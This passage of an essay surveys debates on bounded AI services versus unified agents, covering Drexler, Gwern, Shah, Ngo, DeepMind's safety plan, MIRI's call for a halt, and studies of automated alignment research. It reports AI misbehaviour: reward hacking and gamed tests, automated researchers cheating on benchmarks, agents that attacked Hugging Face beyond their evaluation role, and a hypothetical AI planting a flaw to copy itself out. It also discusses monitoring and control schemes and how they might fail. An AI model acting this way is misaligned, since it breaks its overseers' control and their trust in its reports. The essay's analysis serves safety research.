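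Mitchell and colleagues partly avoid the first problem by defining full autonomy elsewhere as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". This definition would allow an assistant confined to a sealed test computer. But an inspector would then have to judge whether the constraints are adequate, rather than just check whether the system runs its own code.

Bengio and colleagues point out that a user could turn their proposed Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answers, and reporting the results in the next question. The model itself would not change. They suggest that another copy of the Scientist AI could refuse dangerous questions, but someone running the model privately could leave out that check. A regulator would therefore have to look beyond the model to the surrounding program, including its memory,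 its permissions and how long it runs without supervision.

Aguirre accepts that his categories are points on a continuous scale. Laws can set limits on such a scale if regulators can measure the quantity, as speed limits show. Computation is easier to measure than autonomy or generality, which is one reason to regulate it. However, a cap on computation would restrict large systems whether or not they are agents, including a large Scientist AI. If some developers evaded the cap, a guardrail built within it might be too weak to check their agents. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given ability, so regulators would have to keep lowering the cap.

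Strict liability depends less on a sharp boundary. A developer who is unsure whether a product counts as a dangerous agent has a reason to make it less autonomous and stay well within the exemption. A court has to decide the question only if harm occurs. Liability could deter accidents that a company can afford to pay for, but it would be a weak deterrent against a catastrophe that costs far more than the company is worth.

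The most workable approach may be to apply several tests in turn. The amount of computation developers use could determine which of them are inspected, and inspectors could then examine what each system can do without human approval. Drexler draws no sharp line between agents and other systems, so some of the inspectors' decisions would be arbitrary, but they could still reject the systems that are most clearly agents. To judge the rest, they would depend on the agent research that Drexler wants to keep.

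### If others build agents anyway

A common objection to all these proposals is that careful developers will hold back while careless ones build agents anyway. Mitchell and colleagues do not address this objection. They argue that humans should keep some control over any AGI, in response to people who want fully autonomous AI for benefits such as help with climate change or a better understanding of human intelligence. That argument may persuade developers who share their concerns, but it would not stop others from building agents.

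Aguirre argues that governments could enforce limits on AI through the handful of companies that make specialised AI chips, and he expects international agreements to follow as they did for nuclear weapons. He also tries to weaken the motive for racing by arguing that AGI would take power from whoever built it. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI has no bottleneck like enriched uranium. Chips come closest for the largest training runs, but they are a much weaker bottleneck for someone who downloads an existing model and turns it into an agent on hardware already in use.

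Bengio and colleagues agree that only global coordination can end the race, since each company or country gains by racing even if all may lose in the end. They hope non-agentic AI will make an agreement easier by providing many of the benefits more safely. How much non-agentic AI helps depends on what people want from AI. A laboratory can run the experiments that a Scientist AI suggests, but a business that wants software to do its employees' work would find a system that only estimates probabilities a poor substitute.

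Their guardrail does not require everyone to cooperate. The objection that other companies will build agents anyway is a reason to work on guardrails, because if they do, there would be more agents to check. But a guardrail protects people only from agents whose owners install it.

Bengio and colleagues concede that laws and treaties cannot entirely remove the danger from the remaining agents, and that humanity may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a hostile one. They would use the Scientist AI to investigate whether anyone can build such a defender safely, because an untrusted agent might hide back doors in the design. Under this plan, researchers may still have to align a very powerful agent, but they would start later and have a more trustworthy system to help them.

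## Expecting agents anyway: aligning them or halting them

Bengio and colleagues concede that somebody may build unified agents anyway, and other researchers start from that possibility. These researchers expect such agents to outperform any collection of services, so they see little reason to change their research focus even if services come first. They disagree about how to respond. Google DeepMind's safety team works mainly on aligning and overseeing such agents, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which spent years on alignment, now wants governments to halt their development.

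### Why tools might turn into agents

A tool AI answers questions and leaves the action to people. Holden Karnofsky, who proposed it as a safer form of general AI, pointed out that a tool and an agent can both start by working out which action scores best on some measure. The tool then displays that action, as Google Maps does with a route, whereas the agent carries it out, as a self-driving car does.

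The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that this arrangement will not last. Part of the argument is about speed. Suppose a bank takes two hours over each loan application, one for its software and one for a clerk who checks the result. Let *h* be the clerk's share of the time and *s* the factor by which the software gets faster. By Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, the whole process speeds up by

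1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*)

With *h* = 0.5, software that is ten times faster makes the bank only 1.8 times faster, and no software can make it more than twice as fast. The better the software gets, the more the bank gains by removing the clerk. Gwern applies this to high-frequency trading, where a firm that keeps people in the loop cannot compete.

The clerk may also stop being useful as a check. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves the program suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

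Gwern's other argument is that agency makes a system more intelligent. A system learns faster if it can choose what to look at, how long to compute, which examples to train on and which experiments to run. Suppose a program has to find, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a material fails. With random test temperatures, it needs on the order of 1,000 tests. If it picks the temperatures itself, it can test 500 degrees, then 250 or 750, and keep halving the range, which takes only ten tests because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Gwern cites theoretical results in which the number of examples needed for an error of *ε* falls from about 1/*ε* to about log(1/*ε*) when the learner chooses the examples.

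AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is one practical example. It reached professional strength by learning to predict moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that no human game contained. Another is YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that used reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for the results of its actions. The new system accounted for how a recommendation would change what the viewer watched later. One of its developers called the change YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years.

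Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can do whatever a tool can do, and sometimes more, because it can always decline to act. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is pointless. Gwern admits that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train. Regulation and fear of disasters may also slow their adoption, but Gwern expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

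An earlier post, *Tools want to become agents*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering what a tool might recommend. A user might ask a tool for the best plan that makes full use of her resources. The tool is one of those resources, perhaps the most powerful, so the best plan may be to let it act.

These arguments are stronger objections to the Scientist AI, which only reports probabilities, than to services. Drexler never required services to be passive. A service can act, choose its own experiments and run without a clerk, as long as its task has limits. The search for the failure temperature ends after ten tests, and AlphaGo learned by acting but can only play Go. The YouTube case is a bigger problem for Drexler because the improvement came from looking further ahead and steering people. If that is typical, companies will keep lengthening the period over which their systems plan. Gwern,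 who lists Drexler's report as further reading, describes it as arguing that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

### Services first, integrated systems later

Rohin Shah, in his 2019 review of Drexler's report, agreed that services would come first, because engineers can build a structured system sooner and it works with less computation. But he expected integrated systems to replace the services gradually, once developers had enough data, computing power and model capacity. He took the lesson of deep learning to be that one network trained on a whole task tends to beat a system that people have divided into parts. This shift had already happened in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be happening in robotics.

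Speech translation illustrates Shah's point. Engineers can connect three services that turn speech into text, translate the text, and read the translation aloud. The text passed between them omits the speaker's tone, so the last service might read a joke and a threat the same way. A single network that learns the whole task can keep whatever information helps. In Shah's view, the narrow channels that Drexler values for safety also reduce performance.

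Drexler replied in emails that Shah published with his permission. He thought an "illusion of simplicity" makes unified agents seem naturally more integrated, flexible or efficient. Someone who draws a box around a system and labels it "agent" no longer sees the machinery inside, but the agent still needs to perceive, remember, plan and check its work. He also added to his argument about optimisation that a flexible way of computing is useful for a bounded task, however much knowledge or planning the task takes.

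Drexler is right that integration does not remove the work, but Shah's claim is about who designs the divisions inside the system. If training finds better divisions than engineers can, the integrated system performs better even though it has as many parts, and people can no longer read the connections between them. The emails do not answer this point. Language models later provided some evidence for Shah's view, as Drexler partly conceded in 2023.

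Shah's exchange with Drexler led him to separate two questions. Will systems be transparent and modular, or opaque and integrated? And if they are integrated, will they pursue long-term goals? Putting the answers together gives four kinds of system, with examples added here for illustration:

| | Bounded tasks | Long-term goals |
|---|---|---|
| **Modular, with readable connections** | Drexler's services | A company run by many services, all working to raise its share price over decades |
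| **Integrated and opaque** | One network that translates speech | A unified agent |

Shah disagreed with Drexler about the rows but was not sure they disagreed much about the columns. He thought it reasonable to predict that integrated systems would specialise in bounded tasks and not search broadly for long-term plans. He even noted that every existing technique produced systems that optimise over a limited time, which he saw as a reason to expect unified agents to be harder to build. He still worried about inner optimisers, which are networks that learn in training to pursue an objective of their own that may differ from the one their developers rewarded.

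So a researcher can reject only half of the services model. If systems turn out integrated but bounded, she has less use for Drexler's controls on communication between components and more use for interpretability, since nobody designed the internal connections. She also has to check for inner optimisers. The case for studying superintelligent agents with unlimited goals gets stronger only if both of Drexler's answers are wrong.

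### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo (2019), an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, went further in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. He saw a dilemma for Drexler, because a powerful service is hard to make safe by itself, and weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He was still sympathetic to the claim that services would take over most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. For example, a program might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as a lawyer does.

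Ngo used his own essay to illustrate the difficulty of combining services. To write it, he had to keep in mind a general impression of Drexler's ideas, based on conversations, reading and wide background knowledge, and this impression kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how to divide the work between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays. He accepted that a general intelligence may have modules, but doubted that modules with roles people can specify, or even understand, would perform as well as modules that emerge from training. If any part that does useful computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and a collection of services would be as dangerous as any other intelligent agent.

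He also expected many services to need the same abilities. People use much the same abilities to plan a holiday and to plan a building, and training those abilities separately for every task would be wasteful. A single system that had them could also pick up a new task quickly, as people do, without another round of training.

Ngo thought that even if services were developed first, they would come to resemble an agent. A chief executive might get strategic advice from one AI and have another carry it out. Once she could no longer improve on either, the owners would have no reason to keep her, and they might give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

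Something also has to decide which services to combine for each new task, and Ngo imagined an overseer service that would do this. It would need broad knowledge, superhuman planning and no fixed time limit, because it would have to follow complex plans to the end. If the overseer had a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services, in which case the dispute would return to whether that version could compete.

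Ngo's last argument, about which he was less confident, is that technical researchers should concentrate on agents unless work on services is much more tractable. He expected unified agents to overtake services eventually and did not trust global coordination to prevent this. He also thought services much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe, and argued that it is generally easier to reduce a large risk than a small one by the same amount. For example, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, more than the 4.5 removed by cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths.

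The comparison depends on the figures, which Ngo used only as an example. If the risk from services were 10%, cutting it by nine-tenths would remove 9 percentage points. The exception for tractability also matters a lot, because progress is harder on a system that nobody has built than on services that researchers can test. Ngo found the model most valuable as a research agenda. He wanted people to investigate whether systems made of bounded modules are safer than the alternatives, even though he did not expect such systems to prevail.

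### The record of 2025 and 2026

Events have favoured Gwern's view of the demand for agents. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky write that AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in June 2026, criticises the companies for making their systems as autonomous as possible and cutting people out of AI development itself. Gwern described the same process among traders and chess players, and it is now under way among the people who build AI.

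Developers now train these agents on longer tasks than before, but the tasks are still short compared with the plans of a unified agent. Shah, who now leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, discussed this in a December 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, released the following June. He said that reinforcement learning over long sequences of steps had only really begun that year, and he expected developers to extend it to tasks lasting a week or perhaps a month, but not a year. He thought that an agent trained on week-long tasks would, by default, learn to collect as much reward as it could within the week, cheating if necessary, and would need a much longer-term goal to have a reason to seize power. He still takes the danger seriously because what an agent learns on short tasks might carry over to long ones.

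The form of these agents partly supports both Shah and Drexler. Shah describes Gemini, Google's main model, as a single set of parameters that has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from following instructions to speaking many languages. He predicted this integration in 2019, and it looks little like the separately engineered products Drexler started from. But an employee who starts an agent gives it a particular job, and Shah wants the agent to have its own identity and far fewer permissions than the employee. Drexler can point out that both the agent's work and its role are bounded.

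In most of these products, the limits come from instructions, permissions and session length. The underlying model can do far more than the job requires, so its owner can widen the role in minutes. Agents may also exceed their role, as they did in July 2026, when agents that had only been asked to complete an evaluation attacked Hugging Face. The record supports Shah on integration but doesn't settle his other question, whether integrated systems will have long-term goals.

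### What DeepMind's safety team puts first

Shah is also the lead author of DeepMind's own plan. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, consider harms serious enough to significantly damage humanity, and divide the risks according to what goes wrong:

| Risk | Example | Place in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user has the AI help with an attack on critical infrastructure | Main focus |
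| Misalignment | The AI gives answers that it knows are wrong, and its overseers believe them | Main focus |
| Mistakes | The AI overloads a power line because it does not know the line needs repair | Outside the plan, because ordinary safety engineering works well |
| Structural risks | Many people, companies and AI systems together cause harm, with no single one at fault | Outside the plan, because the remedy is often new norms or institutions |

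The plan leaves out much of what the services model would prioritize, including mistakes and structural risks. Mistakes fall under service reliability, and structural risks include the failures of many interacting systems that Critch and Krueger worry about. Shah and colleagues do not dismiss either, but they think existing engineering practice has already made catastrophic human error extremely unlikely and that a single developer can do little about structural risks. They also write that governance is "equally if not more important" than the technical work they describe.

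Their plan rests on several assumptions about how AI will develop. They see no reason for AI to stop at human ability, and they find it plausible that very powerful systems will arrive by 2030. They also think AI may speed up its own development, but they expect no large jump in ability without a large increase in computing power or research effort, so developers can test their methods on each generation before they build the next. They prefer methods they can quickly add to current training methods. They think more fundamental work, such as the theory of rational agents, is worth funding but too slow to be a company's main plan.

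The first line of defence is to train an aligned model. This requires telling good output from bad even when the model knows more than its overseers. In one proposal, two copies of a model criticise each other's answers in front of a human judge. If one copy hides a subtle error in a long calculation, the other has a reason to find it and explain it in terms the judge can follow. Developers would then train the model on these judgements and search for unusual situations in which it still behaves badly.

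The second line assumes that training has failed. Shah and colleagues would treat the model like an employee who might be working for a rival. They would limit its access, log everything it does, and have other AI systems monitor it. A monitor that takes little compute would check all its actions and pass suspicious ones to a better monitor or a person. Wiblin, who interviewed Shah, quotes him as saying that DeepMind will probably use arguments of this kind in the medium term to show that Gemini is safe to use inside the company.

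Monitoring is easier if people can read a model's reasoning. Current models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language, before they answer a hard question. Shah argues that they have to, because information inside the network passes through a limited number of layers and cannot flow back, so the model uses the written text as its working memory. He expects the chain of thought to remain useful for another four or five years, longer than many of his colleagues do. If he is right, an integrated model keeps one readable channel even though its work isn't divided into services.

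One of the team's experiments trains an agent under limits similar to a service's. Suppose an agent has to write tests for a program and then write the program, and gets a reward if the program passes. Easy tests give it a 90% chance of the reward, and thorough ones 40%. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the first step credit for the final reward, so the agent learns to write easy tests. DeepMind's method, MONA, scores each step separately. An overseer judges the tests when the agent writes them, and nothing that happens later can change the score. If the overseer couldn't tell the two sets apart, both would get the same score, so the agent would still gain nothing from writing easy tests.

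The drawback is that the agent learns only what its overseer can appreciate. People judging AlphaGo move by move would have rated its most original moves poorly. Shah suggests that the agent could explain its plans and that other AI systems could help the overseer judge them. He also thinks the more detailed feedback might improve performance at current levels of ability, but the experiments did not test this.

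Shah speaks for himself in the interview, and he recommends work different from his own. If he had to change careers, he would help outsiders examine and grade AI companies or find ways for governments to work faster. He expects AI to speed up technical safety research along with the rest of AI research, provided companies devote computing power to it, but he doubts that governments will be as willing to use AI in their own work. He says even his own team is short of people who can build known safety measures into a complicated product. So although he expects integrated systems to replace services, he does not direct every new researcher to alignment theory.

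### MIRI's turn to halting development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, says it was the first organisation to work on aligning artificial superintelligence as a technical problem. It now says the problem is not on track to be solved before the leading companies succeed in building it. MIRI (2025) plans to work out how to halt the development of superintelligence, from the broad strategy to the small details, and to persuade policymakers to act. Its technical governance team has studied, among other questions, whether anyone could monitor the computing power that matters for the most advanced AI and what an international halt would look like (*MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, 2025).

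Soares, MIRI's president, worked on the technical problem for about a decade before giving up on that approach. He told the Brazilian magazine Exame why in *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026). He thinks that developers who train AI on hundreds of millions of hard problems reinforce whatever behaviour helps to solve them, including gathering resources and cheating. He compares the companies' safety teams to alchemists who fit extractor fans in the laboratory, which are useful but do not make the potion of immortality work.

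Soares's remedy is for the United States and China to treat advanced chips like the material for nuclear weapons, with known locations and international monitoring, because training one of the most advanced models takes tens or hundreds of thousands of them. He believes an agreement between those two countries would be enough to stop any company or third country from going ahead alone. He does not think there are decades to negotiate, but points out that governments often reach agreements quickly in a crisis.

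Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, sees even less value in other work. In The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, he calls anything short of an effective treaty to shut AI down a "sad little consolation prize". According to the article, he considers interpretability research and model testing, important parts of DeepMind's plan, meaningless for the outcome. That follows if such work cannot be finished in time, but it is less convincing if the research could provide the evidence that persuades governments to sign a treaty.

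A halt on these terms would still allow some AI services. According to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*, Soares calls for an end to the training of general-purpose systems but wants research to continue on narrower uses such as cancer treatment and safer self-driving cars. These uses resemble the services Drexler describes. But many of today's services run on general-purpose models, whose training would stop. To prevent superintelligence, the halt would also have to restrict the automated AI research services on which Drexler's model depends.

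### What divides them

Neither DeepMind's team nor MIRI relies on AI services to prevent agents from being built, so the services model cannot explain why they have chosen different work. They also agree that the greatest difficulty is the transition to AI systems strong enough to take over. Shah accepts that this transition will happen at some point and that safety methods will have to work both before and after it. A misaligned system might behave well until then. Soares says that today's systems are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity, and that nobody will get a second chance once AI systems could succeed.

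Shah and Soares differ over how much anyone can learn beforehand. Shah thinks that many of the underlying problems, such as judging work that people cannot follow, will show up early enough to study. DeepMind plans from about three months to five years ahead, and Shah regards it as hubris to claim a solution to every problem of superintelligence now. He does not treat the good behaviour of current models as strong evidence, because they are not yet clever enough to raise the problems that first worried him. Soares thinks the lessons from weak systems will stop applying exactly when people need them. Shah and colleagues assume continuous progress, which helps their case but does not settle the matter, because gradual gains in capability can still lead to sudden failure.

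A further question is what to do while the answer is unknown. Shah finds catastrophic misalignment plausible and says this justifies a good deal of work, but he knows of no argument that it is likely. Soares puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 50%, according to Mint, which also gives an estimate of about 10% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Soares does not think his case needs an exact figure. He told Exame that passengers on a bus heading for a cliff should stop it before they discuss the odds. But people would give up more by stopping AI than by stopping a bus, since they would lose whatever benefits the more general systems would have brought. How much of that loss seems worth accepting depends partly on a person's estimate of the risk.

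Their views of the obstacle to a pause also differ. Shah believes the main one is disagreement about whether AI will take over, and that good evidence would do the most to resolve it. He says that he and many others would change their minds if auditors caught an AI at DeepMind planting a security flaw so that it could copy itself out of the company. On his view, monitoring would either prevent harm or produce the evidence for a halt. MIRI does not want to wait for such a discovery, because a capable system might conceal itself and because governments need a workable plan for a halt before they can carry it out. The two positions are partly compatible, since a government would need the chip-monitoring plans that MIRI is trying to prepare if auditors did find the evidence.

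Some of the difference comes from where each group works. Shah's team can change how Google trains and monitors Gemini, but its role is advisory and it cannot order the company to stop. MIRI has no leading model to make safer, so it gives up less by moving into policy. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, a member of Britain's House of Lords, reports that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed. Hunt sees no sign that the companies can arrange this among themselves and wants governments to do it.

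Other researchers want both new technical work and more time. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of a new nonprofit, Resolution, expects a "phase shift" when models surpass human intelligence, according to Reed (2026), who interviewed him. He is therefore closer to Soares than to Shah on what researchers can learn from current systems. Yet Resolution is investing in neglected lines of research, and Irving discusses whether governments should slow AI development while researchers learn which methods they can trust.

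## Whether services will arrive early enough to make agents safe

Drexler expects AI services to arrive before unified agents, which would give people time even if nobody slows AI development. How much alignment work can wait depends on how long that interval lasts and what people could do with it.

### Preparing without an opponent

Drexler starts from Bostrom's idea of a "superpower". An agent has a superpower in hacking, for example, only if it is substantially better at hacking than the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one agent can have it. Drexler points out that intelligence alone doesn't give an agent this advantage. A program that could break into any of today's banks would have no superpower if the banks had equally capable services protecting them. An agent that arrives after the services would face people who already have superintelligent help, unlike Bostrom's agent,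 which faces only people.

Drexler expects "unopposed preparation" to make those people much harder to overpower. The work would go roughly like this:

1. Services compete in simulated conflicts. Some look for ways to attack, and others design defences. Where the physics is uncertain, the simulation favours the attackers, but the defenders get far more resources.
2. People install the defences that win, with computing power and equipment to spare, before a dangerous agent exists.
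3. Surveillance estimates the most that any untrusted group could physically do.
4. Security systems block threats while interfering with everyone else as little as possible.

During the first two steps, there is no hostile superintelligence to interfere. Drexler thinks a civilisation could devote enormous resources to the preparation. He notes that some operating systems already have mathematical proofs of security, which even a superintelligent hacker could not refute. If the preparation succeeds, people could live alongside agents that don't share their values. Aligning agents would still be useful, but survival would no longer depend on it. Society would also have less reason to cripple or forbid AI systems that deserve to count as persons.

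Drexler has a fallback in case the services do not come first. Suppose developers are about to build an opaque, self-improving system that they don't trust. He would have them return to an earlier saved version and develop it again with a different aim. Competing systems would try to produce a "learning kernel", a compact program that can learn many test tasks, such as translation, chemical synthesis and theorem proving, once it has data and computing power. Developers would keep the kernel with the lowest cost:

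cost = length of the program in bits + *w* × resources it uses

The weight *w* is small, so length matters most. A kernel that stored the geography of Europe would lose to one that didn't, unless geography helped it learn the tasks. Drexler expects this competition to remove almost all knowledge of the world, including whatever a program would need to plan against people. Developers could then build services by training the kernel on data they choose.

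This method needs only a short interval, but it requires developers to stop at the last moment and repeat their work while competitors continue. It also protects better against dangerous knowledge than against dangerous aims, because an aim can be very short. Drexler offers it as an example of what is possible, not as a prescription.

### Why nobody would build an agent at once

Wei Dai accepted that good defences would help but could not see why there would be time to prepare them unopposed. Once very capable services exist, somebody could connect them into an agent or, as Drexler concedes, have them design one. Agents would then appear almost as soon as the services did.

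Shah replied with what he took to be Drexler's answer, although he didn't believe it himself. Services could do any task an agent could, so nobody would need the agent. Dai objected that some people would want one precisely because it might let them take over the world before the defences were ready. Shah suspected that Drexler would deny this too, arguing that an agent would not be much more capable than the services around it. People might try to seize power with services alone, but Shah thought Drexler was arguing only about accidents with agents, not malicious use.

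Dai found this hard to reconcile with Drexler's text. If an agent is no stronger than a group of services, then police and armies prepared for criminals who use services are also prepared for the agent. Yet Drexler discusses at length how to prepare specifically for agents, which suggested to Dai that Drexler expected a delay. Dai's best guess at the reason was a remark in Drexler's report that unified agents are widely believed to require conceptual breakthroughs, while services are not. When asked whether he understood the argument, Shah doubted that he could ever confidently say yes. He thought the early chapters contained Drexler's main model and the later ones mostly answered particular objections.

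The claim that agents add little value therefore answers only part of Dai's question, because someone who wants power may build one anyway. The stronger claim is that agents are no more capable than services. If that is true, an early agent would be less dangerous, but Dai was too quick to conclude that special preparation would then be pointless, because attack can be easier than defence. A single laboratory may be able to make a virus that takes years to protect everyone against, even if both sides have equally good services.

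Language models have since weakened the argument from conceptual breakthroughs, as Drexler partly conceded in 2023. Shah's own reason for expecting a delay was that trained systems have limited time horizons. That reason has held up better, but developers are lengthening those horizons.

Even a real delay may be too short, because services would speed up the attackers' work as well as the defenders'. Suppose that some of the work on each side has to happen at human speed, and that services make the rest *k* times faster. With invented figures:

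| | Months at human speed | Other months of work | Total without services | Total with *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide defences | 24 | 36 | 60 | 27.6 |
| A unified agent | 6 | 66 | 72 | 12.6 |

Without services, the defences are ready a year before the agent, but with services that work ten times faster, they are ready 15 months after it. The order reverses because defence requires passing laws, negotiating with other countries and replacing equipment in thousands of power stations and hospitals, while a company can build an agent on its own premises.

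Drexler could reply that an early agent would still be a small part of a world full of services, since he expects the world's combined AI capacity to far exceed that of any single system. But he also accepts that accelerating progress could put the leading developer far ahead of everyone else. The preparation would then depend on that developer's willingness to protect the others.

Drexler also rejects a benevolent agent that controls the world, partly because powerful groups would try to stop anyone from installing it. Surveillance of every group that might build a weapon could provoke similar resistance. He says the security services should be impartial, but sets aside the question of how governments would come to believe that they are. Without an answer to that question, people could still oppose the preparation even if machines did not.

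### Research with a score to improve

Services could also give researchers more time by doing alignment research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. If so, people could leave more of today's problems to automated researchers, provided these are good enough before unified agents arrive.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten known faults of language models. These include deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy, which is the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. Two of the three researchers have posts at Anthropic, and they built their automated researchers on its model Claude Opus 4.8. Five of these worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, repeating the same steps:

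1. The automated researcher reads a survey of earlier work and the other researchers' results. It proposes a training method and writes a short paper about it before seeing any results.
2. A monitor, which is also Claude, inspects the code. It rejects methods that use test data or copy a stronger model's behaviour.
3. The researcher trains a small, openly available model for about half an hour.
4. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks, and disqualifies it if its general abilities have clearly declined.
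5. The researcher posts the result and starts again.

The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that improves from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers try to maximise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark. If a method closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another, its score is √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40%. If it closes the whole gap on one and none on the other, its score is zero.

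For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen. The benefits carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly reruns of an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. None of these became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their automated researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection.

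Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, to spend up to eight hours each developing a method. They proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. However, the people could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and picking the best of that many raises the score by luck alone. Chen and colleagues therefore do not call this a direct comparison. They think it supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, automated researchers search for promising methods, and people refine what they find. An automated researcher costs about $4 an hour in model use, while the people were paid $150 an hour.

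Human guidance did not help much either. The automated researcher got similar results in 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 in which it chose its own direction. It had read the same literature in both sets of runs, though, so the experiment does not show that it could do without human ideas altogether.

A smaller experiment is closer to what Drexler's sequence would require, because a weaker system helped align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit covering the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released version, which received Anthropic's full training. But the two models differed little in capability, and the early version had already received some alignment training. The study also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further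 training on other tasks.

### Research without one

Much alignment research has no benchmark score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data that no longer resemble its training data. For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and processors for experiments.

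The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would review conference submissions, on a scale from one to six. They gave the persona paper a two and the other a one, both clear rejections. The agents had surveyed the literature, repaired their computing environments and run hundreds of experiments, and this engineering impressed the reviewers. But the agents had abandoned their most ambitious ideas after weak tests on small datasets. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Through fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and they left more than half of the model budget unspent.

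Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew a machine had written what they were reading. They had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced nearly all of the failures, so the result probably isn't peculiar to Claude. Kirgis and colleagues caution that they don't know how much of the leading companies' progress depends on this kind of research. If the companies can make a lot of progress by improving measurable scores, agents could speed up the development of more capable AI well before they could do the less measurable parts of alignment research.

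*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect such an imbalance. It examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people judge whether the next is safe. Even if the agents have no hidden aims, they may produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong. Developers can measure capability directly, but they can't safely give a superintelligent system the means to cause a disaster and see what it does. They have to test something else and judge how well the result predicts the real danger, and human judgement on such questions is often poor.

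Training on human approval makes this worse, because the errors that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Some errors may be unlike any a person would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one agent may also repeat the same mistake across hundreds of studies, which then look like independent confirmation.

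In most sciences, later experiments correct such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that a medium called the aether carried light, until experiment and theory forced them to abandon the idea. But if a false assessment leads people to release a dangerous superintelligence, they may have no chance to correct it. The risk also accumulates over generations of systems. If each assessment had an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving a system, the chance of ten generations without a mistake would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

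These studies suggest that researchers can delegate part of alignment research and should start the rest now. Fixing faults that people can already measure is a good candidate for delegation. Finding unfamiliar faults, designing tests that a capable system cannot game, and deciding when the evidence is good enough are much harder to delegate, and whether anyone can trust the delegated work depends on them.

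### What the companies report about themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures from their own research departments, which outsiders have few ways to check. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August 2026, its research department was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. This figure measures running time, so a day an agent spends on a dead end counts as much as a day that leads to a discovery.

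People still do much of the work of directing the agents. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An AI system judged which tasks had succeeded. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but says it cannot assume that alignment and safety will advance as quickly.

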